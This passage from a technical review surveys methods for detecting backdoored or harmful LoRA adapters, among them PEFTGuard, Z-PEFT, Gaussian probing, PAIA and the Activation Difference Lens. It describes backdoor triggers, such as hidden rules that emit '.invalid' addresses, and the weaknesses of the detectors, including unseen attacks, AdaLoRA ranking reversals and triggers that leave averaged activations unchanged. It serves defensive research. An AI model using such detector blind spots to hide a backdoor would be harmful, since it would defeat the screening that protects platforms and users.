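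Sun and colleagues also claim that PEFTGuard can, without retraining, detect backdoors in adapters with ranks, LoRA variants and attacks it has not seen. Their evidence is good for ranks, since a classifier trained at rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at every other rank from 8 to 2,048. The evidence is much weaker for attacks. They trained on one of the four trigger types in the news data and tested on another. Across the 12 combinations, accuracy was exactly 50% in six, between 54% and 64% in five, and 95% in one. The AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, so PEFTGuard often still ranked backdoored adapters above harmless ones, but the scores of both groups had shifted and the old threshold no longer separated them. A platform would need labelled examples of a new attack to know where to move the threshold.

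They improved this by training on three trigger types at once. They used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place adapters with the same label close together, and then averaged the parameters of three networks trained this way. Accuracy on the fourth trigger type rose to 90–95%, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99.

### Keeping the directions without the raw matrices

Because PEFTGuard multiplies out BA, its input doesn't depend on how the file factors the update. Detectors that use only singular values share this advantage but discard the directions. W2T, the network proposed by Han and colleagues, keeps the directions and uses a much smaller input than PEFTGuard. It works in four steps.

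1. It computes the singular value decomposition of each update and fixes the signs and order of the pieces by a set rule.
2. It turns each piece into a short vector, called a token. Separate learned maps compress u and v, because they belong to different spaces, and σ then rescales and shifts the result.
3. A small transformer compares the pieces of one matrix and merges them, giving more weight to the stronger ones.
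4. A second transformer combines the matrices, using labels for their layer and type, into one vector for the whole adapter.

To test this, Han and colleagues randomly changed the factors of each update while keeping the update itself the same. W2T's internal vector and predictions barely changed. When they fed the raw factors to the network instead, both changed sharply.

This solves the factorisation problem, but some properties of language adapters remain hard to infer from their weights. W2T predicted adapters' scores on a set of science questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. Its AUROC for identifying the emotions in an adapter's training text was only 0.61, while the other networks stayed close to 0.5. Han and colleagues did not test W2T on backdoors, so how well it would detect them is unknown.

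### Attacks that the detector has not seen

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test on new attacks. They argue that a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so a detector should be tested on attacks absent from its training. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, reads more than a short summary of the weights but less than the billion numbers PEFTGuard reads.

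An attention module has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own block of rows in B. Z-PEFT computes singular values separately for each head, without building the full matrix. It describes each head by its eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including concentration, entropy and the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. In the earlier example, the stable rank is 2.0 for the list 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.12 for 5, 1, 1, 1. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and three updates (query, value and their sum), so Z-PEFT feeds 49,152 numbers into a logistic regression.

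Pitzalis and colleagues compared three detectors on PADBench's news adapters. The table gives average AUROCs, except where it shows a range.

| Detector | Same attack in training and test | New attack, after training on one other | New attack, after training on three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| PEFTGuard | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Five-statistic detector | 0.41 to 0.64 (three attacks) | 0.48 | 0.47 |

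Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard are almost perfect on the attacks they were trained on and clearly worse on new ones. Training Z-PEFT on more attacks recovers about half of the loss. Its score still varies widely across pairs of training and test attacks. For the rare-word and sentence-structure triggers, it scored 0.60 when trained on one and tested on the other, and 0.78 when the two were swapped. Its best score on any pair was 0.996.

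The comparison is not entirely fair to PEFTGuard, because Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training on three attacks to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues had reported AUROCs averaging 0.96 on the same four attacks for PEFTGuard's best version, which uses contrastive learning and averaged networks. That is slightly above Z-PEFT's 0.94. The gap means little, since the two papers may have divided the adapters differently, but the results don't show that Z-PEFT's features work better than PEFTGuard's best version.

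For the last row of the table, Pitzalis and colleagues tested the earlier form of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which merges the attention projections and produces five numbers instead of 20. It did poorly even when the training and test attacks were the same, so unfamiliar attacks cannot be the main reason it failed. The PADBench adapters belong to a larger base model and include only query and value updates. They also spread their changes over all the layers, while the detector still reads just one. Nobody has published a test of the 20-number version on these adapters, so its 100% accuracy has so far been shown only for adapters made in the same way as those in its own benchmark.

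In a second set of tests, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on adapters from 23 combinations of dataset, attack, LoRA variant and rank. Its AUROC was 0.9986 on new adapters from the same combinations. When they left one combination out of training at a time, the AUROC for the "SolidGoldMagikarp" adapters fell from 1.000 to 0.635, even though the detector had trained on adapters from the same family of instruction data with the Manchester United trigger. For the harder set at rank 256, it fell to 0.887. Z-PEFT scored 0.9999 on those same adapters when it was trained only on other ranks of the harder set. The wider mixture seems to have made this case harder, perhaps because one linear rule had to fit many kinds of backdoor.

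Pitzalis and colleagues calculated how much each statistic contributed to Z-PEFT's scores, and their results also suggest that these statistics do not isolate any mark common to all backdoors. Concentration and kurtosis mattered most for the rare-word attack, while stable rank mattered most for adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. No layer or head was consistently important.

### When the ranking turns upside down

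The detectors also failed most strikingly on AdaLoRA adapters. AdaLoRA writes each update in a form close to a singular value decomposition and drops weak pieces during training, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters, meaning that it scored every backdoored adapter lower than every harmless one. Z-PEFT scored 0.263 when its training left out AdaLoRA. Both detectors were perfect on AdaLoRA adapters when their training included them, so the weights do contain the information, but the rule learned from other adapters ranks AdaLoRA adapters in the wrong direction. This is worse than a score near 0.5, because an examiner who checked the top-ranked adapters first would start with the harmless ones.

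Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found a similar reversal while looking for harmful training in general. The study used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten learned from good answers by ordinary supervised training. Another 14 were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these learned to favour harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. Ten more were made by calculating a change in the model's activations and writing it directly into the LoRA matrices. The remaining four came from an earlier experiment.

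Paul's classifier used the size and shape of each update's spectrum, as the other detectors do, and also measured how closely the update's leading output directions matched those of the good adapters. It separated good adapters from bad ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00) on 11 test adapters. But the good adapters came from supervised training and the bad ones from other methods, so the classifier could have been detecting the training method.

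The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem because both groups used DPO with the same settings. The AUROC was again 1.00, but on only five test adapters. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so some test adapters were probably very similar to training ones. Still, the directions contributed far more than the size of the update, which fits the results for image adapters. In a pilot experiment, size alone did not distinguish the two groups.

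Paul then tested a classifier trained on DPO adapters against adapters made by direct calculation. It rated every calculated adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. This is weaker evidence than the AdaLoRA result because the calculated adapters produced incoherent text at every strength Paul tried. The test therefore reveals little about how the classifier would treat a working adapter made by another method.

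Unlike the backdoor studies, this study also compared the classifier's scores with behaviour. Adapters trained with DPO to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, against 11.2% for good adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between weight score and compliance was 0.72. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the two groups. Scores were near 0.001 for good adapters and 0.999 for DPO adapters, so they provide little basis for predicting how harmful a particular adapter is.

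### Matching everything except the backdoor

A perfect score on familiar attacks shows that the backdoored and harmless adapters differ in their weights and that a classifier can learn the difference from a modest number of examples. A platform could use such a detector to screen for repeated uploads from a known attack. But to show that the backdoor causes the difference, researchers need harmless adapters that match the backdoored ones in every other respect.

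Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built controls of this kind, mostly for full fine-tunes of a small language model. The backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Some clean models were also trained on answers containing ".invalid" addresses, but only for tasks that asked for them. Their training data contained the suspicious word as often as the backdoored models' data did, but without a hidden rule to learn. Bulut's detector, a language model that reads a one-page summary of the weight changes, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 ordinary clean ones. It flagged 2 and 3 models in two control groups of 320. These low counts are mainly due to the summary, which rarely listed the suspicious word for the control models.

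The same detector flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Half of its summary depends on the last layer's MLP, which those adapters left unchanged. Bulut does not conclude that adapters are unreadable in general. The statistical detectors would benefit just as much from tests on control adapters, which saw the trigger and the unusual output in training but did not learn to connect them. If PEFTGuard or the 20-number detector flagged these controls, its high accuracy would partly reflect the vocabulary of the training data.

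Even a detector that passed this test would find hidden rules whether or not they were harmful. Bulut also trained models that changed a variable name or added a harmless header to a web request when the input contained a trigger phrase. A spectral signature gives no obvious way to tell such a rule from a malicious one, because the difference depends on what the output does and what the adapter's maker had agreed to deliver.

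## How do detectors that run the adapted model work?

Detectors that run the adapted model need an input, but an examiner rarely knows which prompts an adapter responds to. Gaussian probing avoids this problem by using random noise. PAIA, which checks whether an image adapter has learned a particular subject, uses a few pictures of that subject. The Activation Difference Lens, a method for language models, uses ordinary web text unrelated to the adapter.

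### Gaussian probing

In Stable Diffusion and Flux, the denoiser works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Gaussian probing, as Suriyakumar and colleagues carry it out, uses the denoiser but not the decoder.

1. Load the adapter into the base model.
2. Draw m arrays of random numbers from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, each the size of the denoiser's input. These are the probes, ν₁ to νₘ.
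3. Run the adapted model on each probe for T denoising steps, without a prompt. They used 30 steps.
4. At every step t, record the activations of a chosen layer, H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν), where Δ stands for all the adapter's weight changes.
5. Average the recordings over steps and probes:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ).

6. Train a linear classifier on these averages, using adapters with known training data. In the main application it chooses between harmless, adult and CSAM adapters.

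The length of Φ depends only on the recorded layer, so it is the same for adapters of any rank. An adapter can affect Φ whichever layers of the denoiser it changes, even if it leaves the attention layers alone. A change before the recorded layer alters the activations there directly. A change after it alters the denoiser's output, which becomes the input to the next step and so can alter the activations recorded then.

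As m grows, Φ approaches the average response to all possible noise. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 1,024 probes per adapter in their controlled study, but only four for the CSAM adapters on FLUX. An average over four probes depends heavily on which noise is drawn, so they gave every adapter the same noise and used a denoising procedure that adds no randomness of its own. The shared noise may not have been necessary, since in a check, classifiers could not distinguish averages over one subset of the probes from averages over another.

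### What the average measures

For a small update, Suriyakumar and colleagues approximate its effect on the activations as

H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ(ν) vec(Δ).

The second term on the left is the activation in the base model, and vec(Δ) is the list of all the weight changes. Jₜ(ν) is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each activation and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the change in its row's activation per unit change in its column's weight. If a weight hardly matters for the inputs that noise produces, its column is close to zero, so changing that weight adds almost nothing to the result. A raw list of weights would include the change regardless of its effect on the activations.

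The simplest case is a single layer whose output the examiner records directly. The shift caused by input x is then exactly ΔWx, and its average is ΔWx̄, where x̄ is the average input. For the earlier update with a single cue, this average lies along the direction that u₁ recovers from the weights, or is zero if the average input is perpendicular to the cue. Gaussian probing therefore adds information about how strongly typical inputs trigger the update.

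In this example, averaging can also hide the update's effect. If half the inputs match the cue and half are its exact opposite, the shifts cancel and Φ does not change, even though the update affects every input. Unlike u₁, Φ is also not automatically independent of the update's size. In the linear approximation, doubling the update doubles the shift, so using noise as the input does not by itself prevent a classifier from relying on size.

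The formula for Φ does not subtract the base model's activations. This subtraction is unnecessary because all adapters for one base model receive the same noise, so the base model's contribution is constant across them. A linear classifier can offset that constant with its bias term.

### Why noise, and why no picture

The probes are Gaussian noise, which the denoiser normally handles because every ordinary generation starts from it. They require no guess about future prompts and don't depend on how the adapter was trained. Other methods that run a network on probes often adjust them to best separate the classes. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the adjusted probes might make the model produce CSAM, and searching for such inputs could count as intent to generate it. Fixed noise avoids that risk, but a run without a prompt may hardly activate a part of the adapter that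 responds only to certain words in the prompt.

The method doesn't produce an image, both because of the law on generating CSAM and because the activations can be used instead. For the second reason, Suriyakumar and colleagues rely on earlier research into the middle block of the U-Net, where activations correspond to recognisable attributes that people have used to edit images. However, the last denoising step leaves a finished latent, which the decoder could turn into an image. The method differs from generation in that nobody runs the decoder, and a platform would want legal advice on whether that difference is enough where it operates.

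### Combining layers

Suriyakumar and colleagues also started from the middle block when choosing which layers to record. No single layer was best on every measure on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so they added others. For SDXL they recorded the middle block and a layer from each half of the U-Net. For FLUX they recorded one layer from each third of the transformer, separately for text and image. They trained a classifier for each layer and combined the predictions by averaging the probabilities, learning a weight for each layer or training a further classifier on the predictions. They also tried joining all the activations into one long vector, and found that the choice among these methods made little difference.

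The text encoder matters more. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained one collection of adapters themselves, choosing at random whether each would change the text encoder, the denoiser or both, so about a third changed only the text encoder. The denoiser's activations did not reveal these adapters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using both parts raised the share of positives detected by 28 percentage points over the better part alone, and the AUROC by 0.067. The gains on SDXL and FLUX were smaller.

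### PAIA: testing for one named subject

Unlike Gaussian probing, PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing) does not need a collection of labelled adapters. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, designed it to test whether an adapter has learned one concept, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character. The examiner defines the concept with about ten pictures. "Image-free" means only that the method generates no pictures. Because it needs pictures of the target, it cannot lawfully be used to test for CSAM.

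A denoiser learns by predicting the noise in a picture to which the training program has added a known amount. PAIA repeats this exercise on the examiner's pictures. It adds noise ε to a picture's latent to produce zₜ, where a larger t means more noise, and compares the prediction errors of the adapted and base models:

calibrated error = ‖ε_adapted(zₜ, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_base(zₜ, p) − ε‖².

Here p is the prompt. A negative value means the adapter improved the prediction, as one would expect if its training data contained the concept.

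Subtracting the base model's error matters because some pictures are easy for any model. Suppose the base model's error is 0.30 on a portrait of the target and 0.10 on a simple unrelated drawing, and the adapted model's errors are 0.24 and 0.11. The adapted model's error is still lower on the drawing, but the calibrated error is −0.06 for the portrait and +0.01 for the drawing, so the detector correctly picks the portrait.

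PAIA also has to work without knowing the right prompt. In cross-attention, each image region's weights over the prompt tokens sum to one. Yuan and colleagues show that the layer's sensitivity to the prompt contains the factor diag(S) − SSᵀ, where S is the list of weights. This factor shrinks as the weight concentrates on one token. With two tokens, its entries are ±0.25 when the weights are equal, but only ±0.0099 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. In the adapters they measured, the weight moved during the later steps to the marker that opens every prompt. Where the weight goes matters because the formula has a second term that does not shrink. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives the opening marker the same vector whatever words follow, so a region that attends only to the marker takes nothing from the prompt's words.

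PAIA can therefore use the later steps safely without the right prompt, but those steps mostly refine texture. The earlier steps settle the main shapes and distinguish concepts better, but they depend more on the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compromise by using what they call the conditional calibrated error. In the later half of the process, PAIA uses the whole adapter. In the earlier half, it removes the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and keeps the rest. This improved accuracy in most of their comparisons. If an adapter changes only cross-attention, this removal makes the adapted and base models identical in the earlier half, so the error there is exactly zero.

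To determine what counts as a low error, PAIA calculates the errors for 100 to 200 pictures of unrelated concepts and trains an Isolation Forest on them. This algorithm splits the data at random and labels a point an outlier if it takes only a few splits to separate. If the target's errors are outliers, PAIA reports that the adapter has learned the concept. The algorithm flags unusually high errors as well as low ones, so a picture that the adapter handles unusually badly could also trigger a false alarm.

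PAIA measures the denoiser's predicted noise, which is an output, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as examining internal behaviour. It is therefore closer to an output-based detector than to Gaussian probing, but it never generates an image.

### PAIA on real adapters

Yuan and colleagues first tested PAIA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters they had trained on celebrities and cartoon characters. PAIA was 92% accurate on both. They compared it with six conventional output-based methods, which find a prompt for the concept, generate pictures and pass them to an image classifier. The best reached 75% on celebrities and 79% on cartoon characters. PAIA worked almost as well with automatically generated captions as with the original training prompts, and only slightly worse with an empty prompt.

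They then downloaded 690 adapters from CivitAI and tested each with ten pictures of its own concept and ten unrelated pictures. The reported accuracy, precision and recall match the following counts exactly if each set of ten pictures received one verdict.

| Subject | Adapters | Own concept detected | Unrelated concept wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 162 | 9 (5.2%) |
| Cartoons | 145 | 140 | 4 (2.8%) |
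| Video games | 192 | 187 | 11 (5.7%) |
| Films | 179 | 168 | 15 (8.4%) |

Overall, PAIA found 95% of the concepts and raised a false alarm in 5.7% of the unrelated tests. That is a good result for checking one adapter for one concept, but at this rate a company that checked every upload against a list of 100 protected characters would get between five and six false matches per adapter. Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film, which a list of protected characters is likely to include. The sample may also have been easier than average, since Yuan and colleagues chose the most downloaded adapters and left out those trained on a style.

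### A proposal that combines reading and running

*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that combines embedding analysis, classification of denoising trajectories, parameter inspection and encoding by a neural network. It draws on both approaches, since parameter inspection needs only the weights but following a trajectory requires running the denoiser. The paper's keywords include Radon–Nikodym theory, which concerns ratios between probability distributions, so the trajectory part may compare how likely the adapted and base models are to follow the same path.

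The same title appears on a problem brief for ESGI, a study group where mathematicians work on questions from industry. The task is to infer the main concepts in an adapter's training data without generating pictures or knowing the intended prompts, and the brief suggests image-free auditing as one possible approach. It also distinguishes what a model can produce from what its maker trained it to produce, which a test of capability alone would not do. Budd and colleagues leave controlled experiments to future work, so their framework is still a research plan, with no accuracy results to compare with those of the other methods.

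### The Activation Difference Lens

A language model takes words as input, so Gaussian noise is not a natural probe for it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use unrelated text instead. They run the base and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculate the average difference:

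δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ).

With a LoRA, an examiner can get both sets of activations from one copy of the model by switching the adapter on and off.

Averaging removes most of what varies from text to text and leaves the constant part of the change. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take both pictures and text, and also uses blank images, shuffled images and Gaussian noise as inputs. These inputs contain no coherent picture, so the change that remains is mainly the constant part. The method resembles Gaussian probing but explicitly subtracts the base model.

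A classifier could use δ̄ directly, but Minder and colleagues want a description of the training data, so they translate δ̄ into words in two ways. One is the logit lens, which multiplies δ̄ by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens give a list of words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that δ̄ comes from the middle of the network, and the logit lens assumes the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. They tried correcting for those layers with an averaged Jacobian, but the results for this method were mixed.

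Patchscope, the other translation method, uses the model itself to decode δ̄. The examiner writes a prompt of several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word, then inserts a scaled copy of δ̄ at the last position. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted vector. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens. Depending on the model and the kind of training, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

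The examiner can also steer the model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations while it answers ordinary questions. Minder and colleagues used the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. When they steered a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about how to bake a cake. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope still listed "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", words that a search of the training data would not have found.

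### How much the lens reveals

For their main experiment, Minder and colleagues collected 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the model with the preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model was trained to do, using a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. For most kinds of model, a grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required specific details.

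| Information available to the agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

The lens results alone helped the agent far more than 50 prompts did. Minder and colleagues report a more than thirtyfold gain on details, but that ratio is so large because the baseline was only 1%. The 30% reached with the lens is more informative. The agent usually found the topic but usually missed the specifics. Other agents and graders gave similar results. The experiment did not measure a false positive rate, however, because every model in it had a narrow training objective.

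The method does not require the exact starting model. In a test on ten models with false facts, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, so the difference also included everything learned in chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly.

Unrelated text gives a weaker signal than relevant text. In the 2026 study *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, prompts from the secret-word game shifted the activations of models trained on that game three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. An examiner who suspects a particular topic could therefore get a clearer signal by using text about it. The limitation is more serious for backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the lens can find a backdoor only if it affects how the model processes ordinary text. If a backdoor changes nothing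 until its trigger appears, the average difference contains no information about it. Diff Mining, an output-based method that lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on unrelated text, has the same limitation.

### Why the test models may be too easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes a model trained on baking to have baking-related activations even when it processes an unrelated web page. If every training text is about baking, a constant shift in the activations towards baking improves the predictions on all of them, and the data contains no unrelated texts on which the shift would make predictions worse.

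They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the same part from the base model. As expected, all three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which means the constant push had been making those predictions worse. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse on web text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

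If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. When Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, 4,000 samples were enough to reduce the trace substantially, and with 40,000 samples the agent's average grade never rose above 2. They also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. They warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, and that success on them may overstate how well such methods work.

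In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this warning with 61 small models. They used several training methods to give each model one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Minder and colleagues had not done this. In their experiment, the added web text also made the models learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

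Szablewski and colleagues measured readability with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With behaviour matched, adding an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. The training method mattered more. Models that acquired the habit during a normal, broad training stage, or from the answers of another model that already had it, were often among the hardest to read. The oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of cases for these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Readability declined similarly when measured with steering and the logit lens.

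Narrow training is a less serious objection for adapters than for general chat models, because many adapters are trained for one narrow purpose. The result for models trained on another model's answers is more troubling, because people often generate fine-tuning data this way, and adapters trained on it could be considerably harder to read than the 33 models in the main experiment.

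## Which approach is more accurate on image adapters?

Neither approach has been shown to be more accurate in general, because nobody has yet run the best version of each on the same adapters. Two research groups have compared the approaches directly on image adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues found Gaussian probing more reliable than a classifier that reads weights, especially on real CSAM adapters. Africa and colleagues found that u₁, a feature computed from the weights alone, was more accurate than Gaussian probing at recognising age and animal genus, but slightly less accurate at recognising seven broad subjects. These findings are compatible because the groups used different weight features, versions of probing and targets.

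### Harmless and pornographic adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with random projection, a weight-only method that compresses each layer's update to 256 numbers. Each number is the sum of all the update's entries, each multiplied by a fixed random coefficient. Adapters with similar updates get similar numbers, so a classifier can still compare them. But random projection, like a raw list of weights, keeps changes that have no effect on the picture. It also preserves the size of the update, since doubling the update doubles all 256 numbers.

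The researchers first compared the two methods on 2,000 adapters they had trained themselves, half on harmless pictures and half on pornography. The harmless pictures came from seven collections (they count six but list seven), including everyday photographs and paintings. The pornography came from three collections, one of them anime drawings. They chose each adapter's settings at random, with ranks from 4 to 256, learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 100, and between 1 and 1,000 training steps.

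In ordinary cross-validation, both methods were almost perfect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat this accuracy as an upper bound, because uploaded adapters vary in ways that theirs did not. It is still surprisingly high. The adapters were trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, so about half should have had ten steps or fewer, and an adapter has no effect on the model before training. Either the subject leaves a detectable trace almost immediately, or something other than the subject helped to separate the two groups.

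The source of the pictures could be an obvious confound, so leave-dataset-out testing is meant to rule it out by testing on collections not used in training. In that test, reading the weights worked better than probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, but worse on SDXL. The weight-only method's lead on two of the three base models may be fragile because there were only three pornographic collections to hold out.

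Suriyakumar and colleagues nevertheless prefer probing, because they think the weights gave better results by capturing differences between datasets unrelated to harmful content. To check, they trained classifiers to tell which of two datasets an adapter was trained on, repeating this for different pairs. A feature that reflects only harmful content should separate a pornographic dataset from a harmless one, but not two datasets of the same kind. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing had average AUROCs near chance for datasets of the same kind and high AUROCs for datasets of different kinds. The projected weights separated the datasets in every case. On SDXL, probing also picked up some differences between datasets of the same kind.

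This experiment shows what information each feature contains, but not which information the pornography detector used. Memorising which collections were pornographic would not help a detector on a new collection. Dataset identity could explain the weights' lead only if the pornographic collections shared some property besides pornography, such as image quality, that the harmless ones lacked. That is possible, but the pairwise test doesn't show it. The SDXL result also counts against this explanation, because there probing did carry information about the dataset and still generalised better than the weights.

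Probing's near-chance scores may also mean that its feature is coarse. The harmless collections include both paintings and photographs, and the pornographic ones include both drawings and video stills. These are large visible differences, as much in content as in source, yet on average the feature barely distinguishes them. Coarseness does no harm in detecting whether an adapter is pornographic, but it would be a handicap on finer questions.

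### The size of the update as a shortcut

A better argument for probing comes from adapters that other people made. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected SDXL adapters from CivitAI, 493 harmless and 525 pornographic. (They give the total as 1,118, but the two groups add up to 1,018.) They labelled each adapter using its description, user flags and a classifier run on its gallery images. The two methods performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 0.920 for the projected weights and 0.924 for probing. Both scores are well below the near-perfect scores in the controlled study. Wrong labels may account for part of the drop, since many adapters that uploaders label as harmless are pornographic.

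Although the two classifiers tied, they worked differently. In this sample, update size alone predicted the label about as well as the projected weights did. To test whether the weight classifier relied on size, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained both classifiers on the original adapters. They then rescaled every layer's update in the test adapters to a Frobenius norm of 1, so that size could no longer predict the label.

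For example, suppose a classifier that depends on size computes 2x − 3 from a single projected number x and flags the adapter if the result is positive. An update with x = 2 scores 1, so the classifier flags it. Halving the update gives x = 1 and a score of −1, so the classifier doesn't flag it, even though its direction is the same.

| Classifier | AUROC, original adapters | AUROC, size removed |
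|---|---|---|
| Projected weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The weight classifier's false positive rate also rose, by 20%. Probing improved slightly, but the gain is probably best treated as no change. These results are good evidence that the weight classifier had used size as a shortcut, though not size alone, since 0.832 is still far above chance.

The size of the drop is less certain. The confidence interval for the weight-based score widened from ±0.012 to ±0.095, and its upper end, 0.927, is now above the original score. The experiment also combines the effect of losing the shortcut with the effect of testing on inputs scaled differently from the training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not train a classifier on rescaled updates from the beginning. Such a classifier could not have learned the shortcut and might have scored higher than 0.832.

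The u₁ method already includes this correction, so its AUROC stayed at 0.992 when Africa and colleagues equalised the norms of their age adapters. The shortcut therefore comes from features that retain size, and a weight-only detector can avoid it.

Probing's stability is more impressive than Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest. The rescaling changed the model that probing examined, although they describe the adapter's behaviour as intact, because giving every layer the same norm strengthens some layers relative to others. Behaviour would stay the same only if every layer changed by the same factor and the user compensated with the strength setting. Probing's features survived the change on these adapters, though nothing in the method guarantees that they would.

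### Adapters made for child sexual abuse material

In the test closest to the problem platforms face, Suriyakumar and colleagues used real CSAM adapters held by authorised bodies and, for comparison, about 1,000 harmless and pornographic adapters from CivitAI.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Found by Gaussian probing | Highest miss rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
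| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

Probing found every one. The last column shows how uncertain the results are with such small samples. A detector that misses 15% of such adapters would still have about a 5% chance of catching 18 out of 18. The calculation assumes that the adapters are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one person made several of them.

In the paper's tests, the detector caught every CSAM adapter but also wrongly flagged some other adapters, so its overall accuracy was below 100%. The 100% accuracy that Zewe reports in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an article from MIT's news office, is the detector's recall, the share of CSAM adapters it caught. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in deployment.

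The researchers' figures for these false alarms seem inconsistent. In the main text, they report that the rates were highest for FLUX, where the detector labelled 4.21% of harmless adapters and 1.90% of pornographic ones as CSAM, but in a figure caption they give a rate of 2–4% for pornographic adapters. Both statements can be true if "highest" applies only to harmless adapters and the 1.90% for FLUX, rounded to 2%, is the bottom of the caption's range. Otherwise, one of them is wrong. A cautious platform would plan for about 4% in both groups. Some flags on pornographic adapters may be correct, because an uploader could have trained on CSAM without saying so, and the researchers recommend inspecting those adapters.

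FLUX's higher rate on harmless adapters may be due to the small number of noise samples. Because of computing and security limits, Suriyakumar and colleagues could use only four per FLUX adapter, compared with 512 for the others.

The projected weights did much worse than probing at separating CSAM adapters from the rest. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 and varied widely across folds, matching probing on some. The two methods performed about equally on the easier task of separating harmless adapters from pornographic ones, which had hundreds of examples of each.

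Both methods' results may partly reflect where the adapters came from. The harmless and pornographic adapters all came from CivitAI, while the CSAM adapters came through authorised bodies, and Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately withhold where those bodies obtained them. If the CSAM adapters came from a different community, they may also differ in training software, in the layers they change or in the derived version of the base model used to train them. A detector could use any of these differences. The researchers investigated this problem for pornography, but they could not hold out a source of CSAM adapters in the same way, at least not publicly. Probing's results in the rescaling test make it less likely that the size of the update explains its success here, but they don't rule out the other differences.

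### Gaussian probing against u₁

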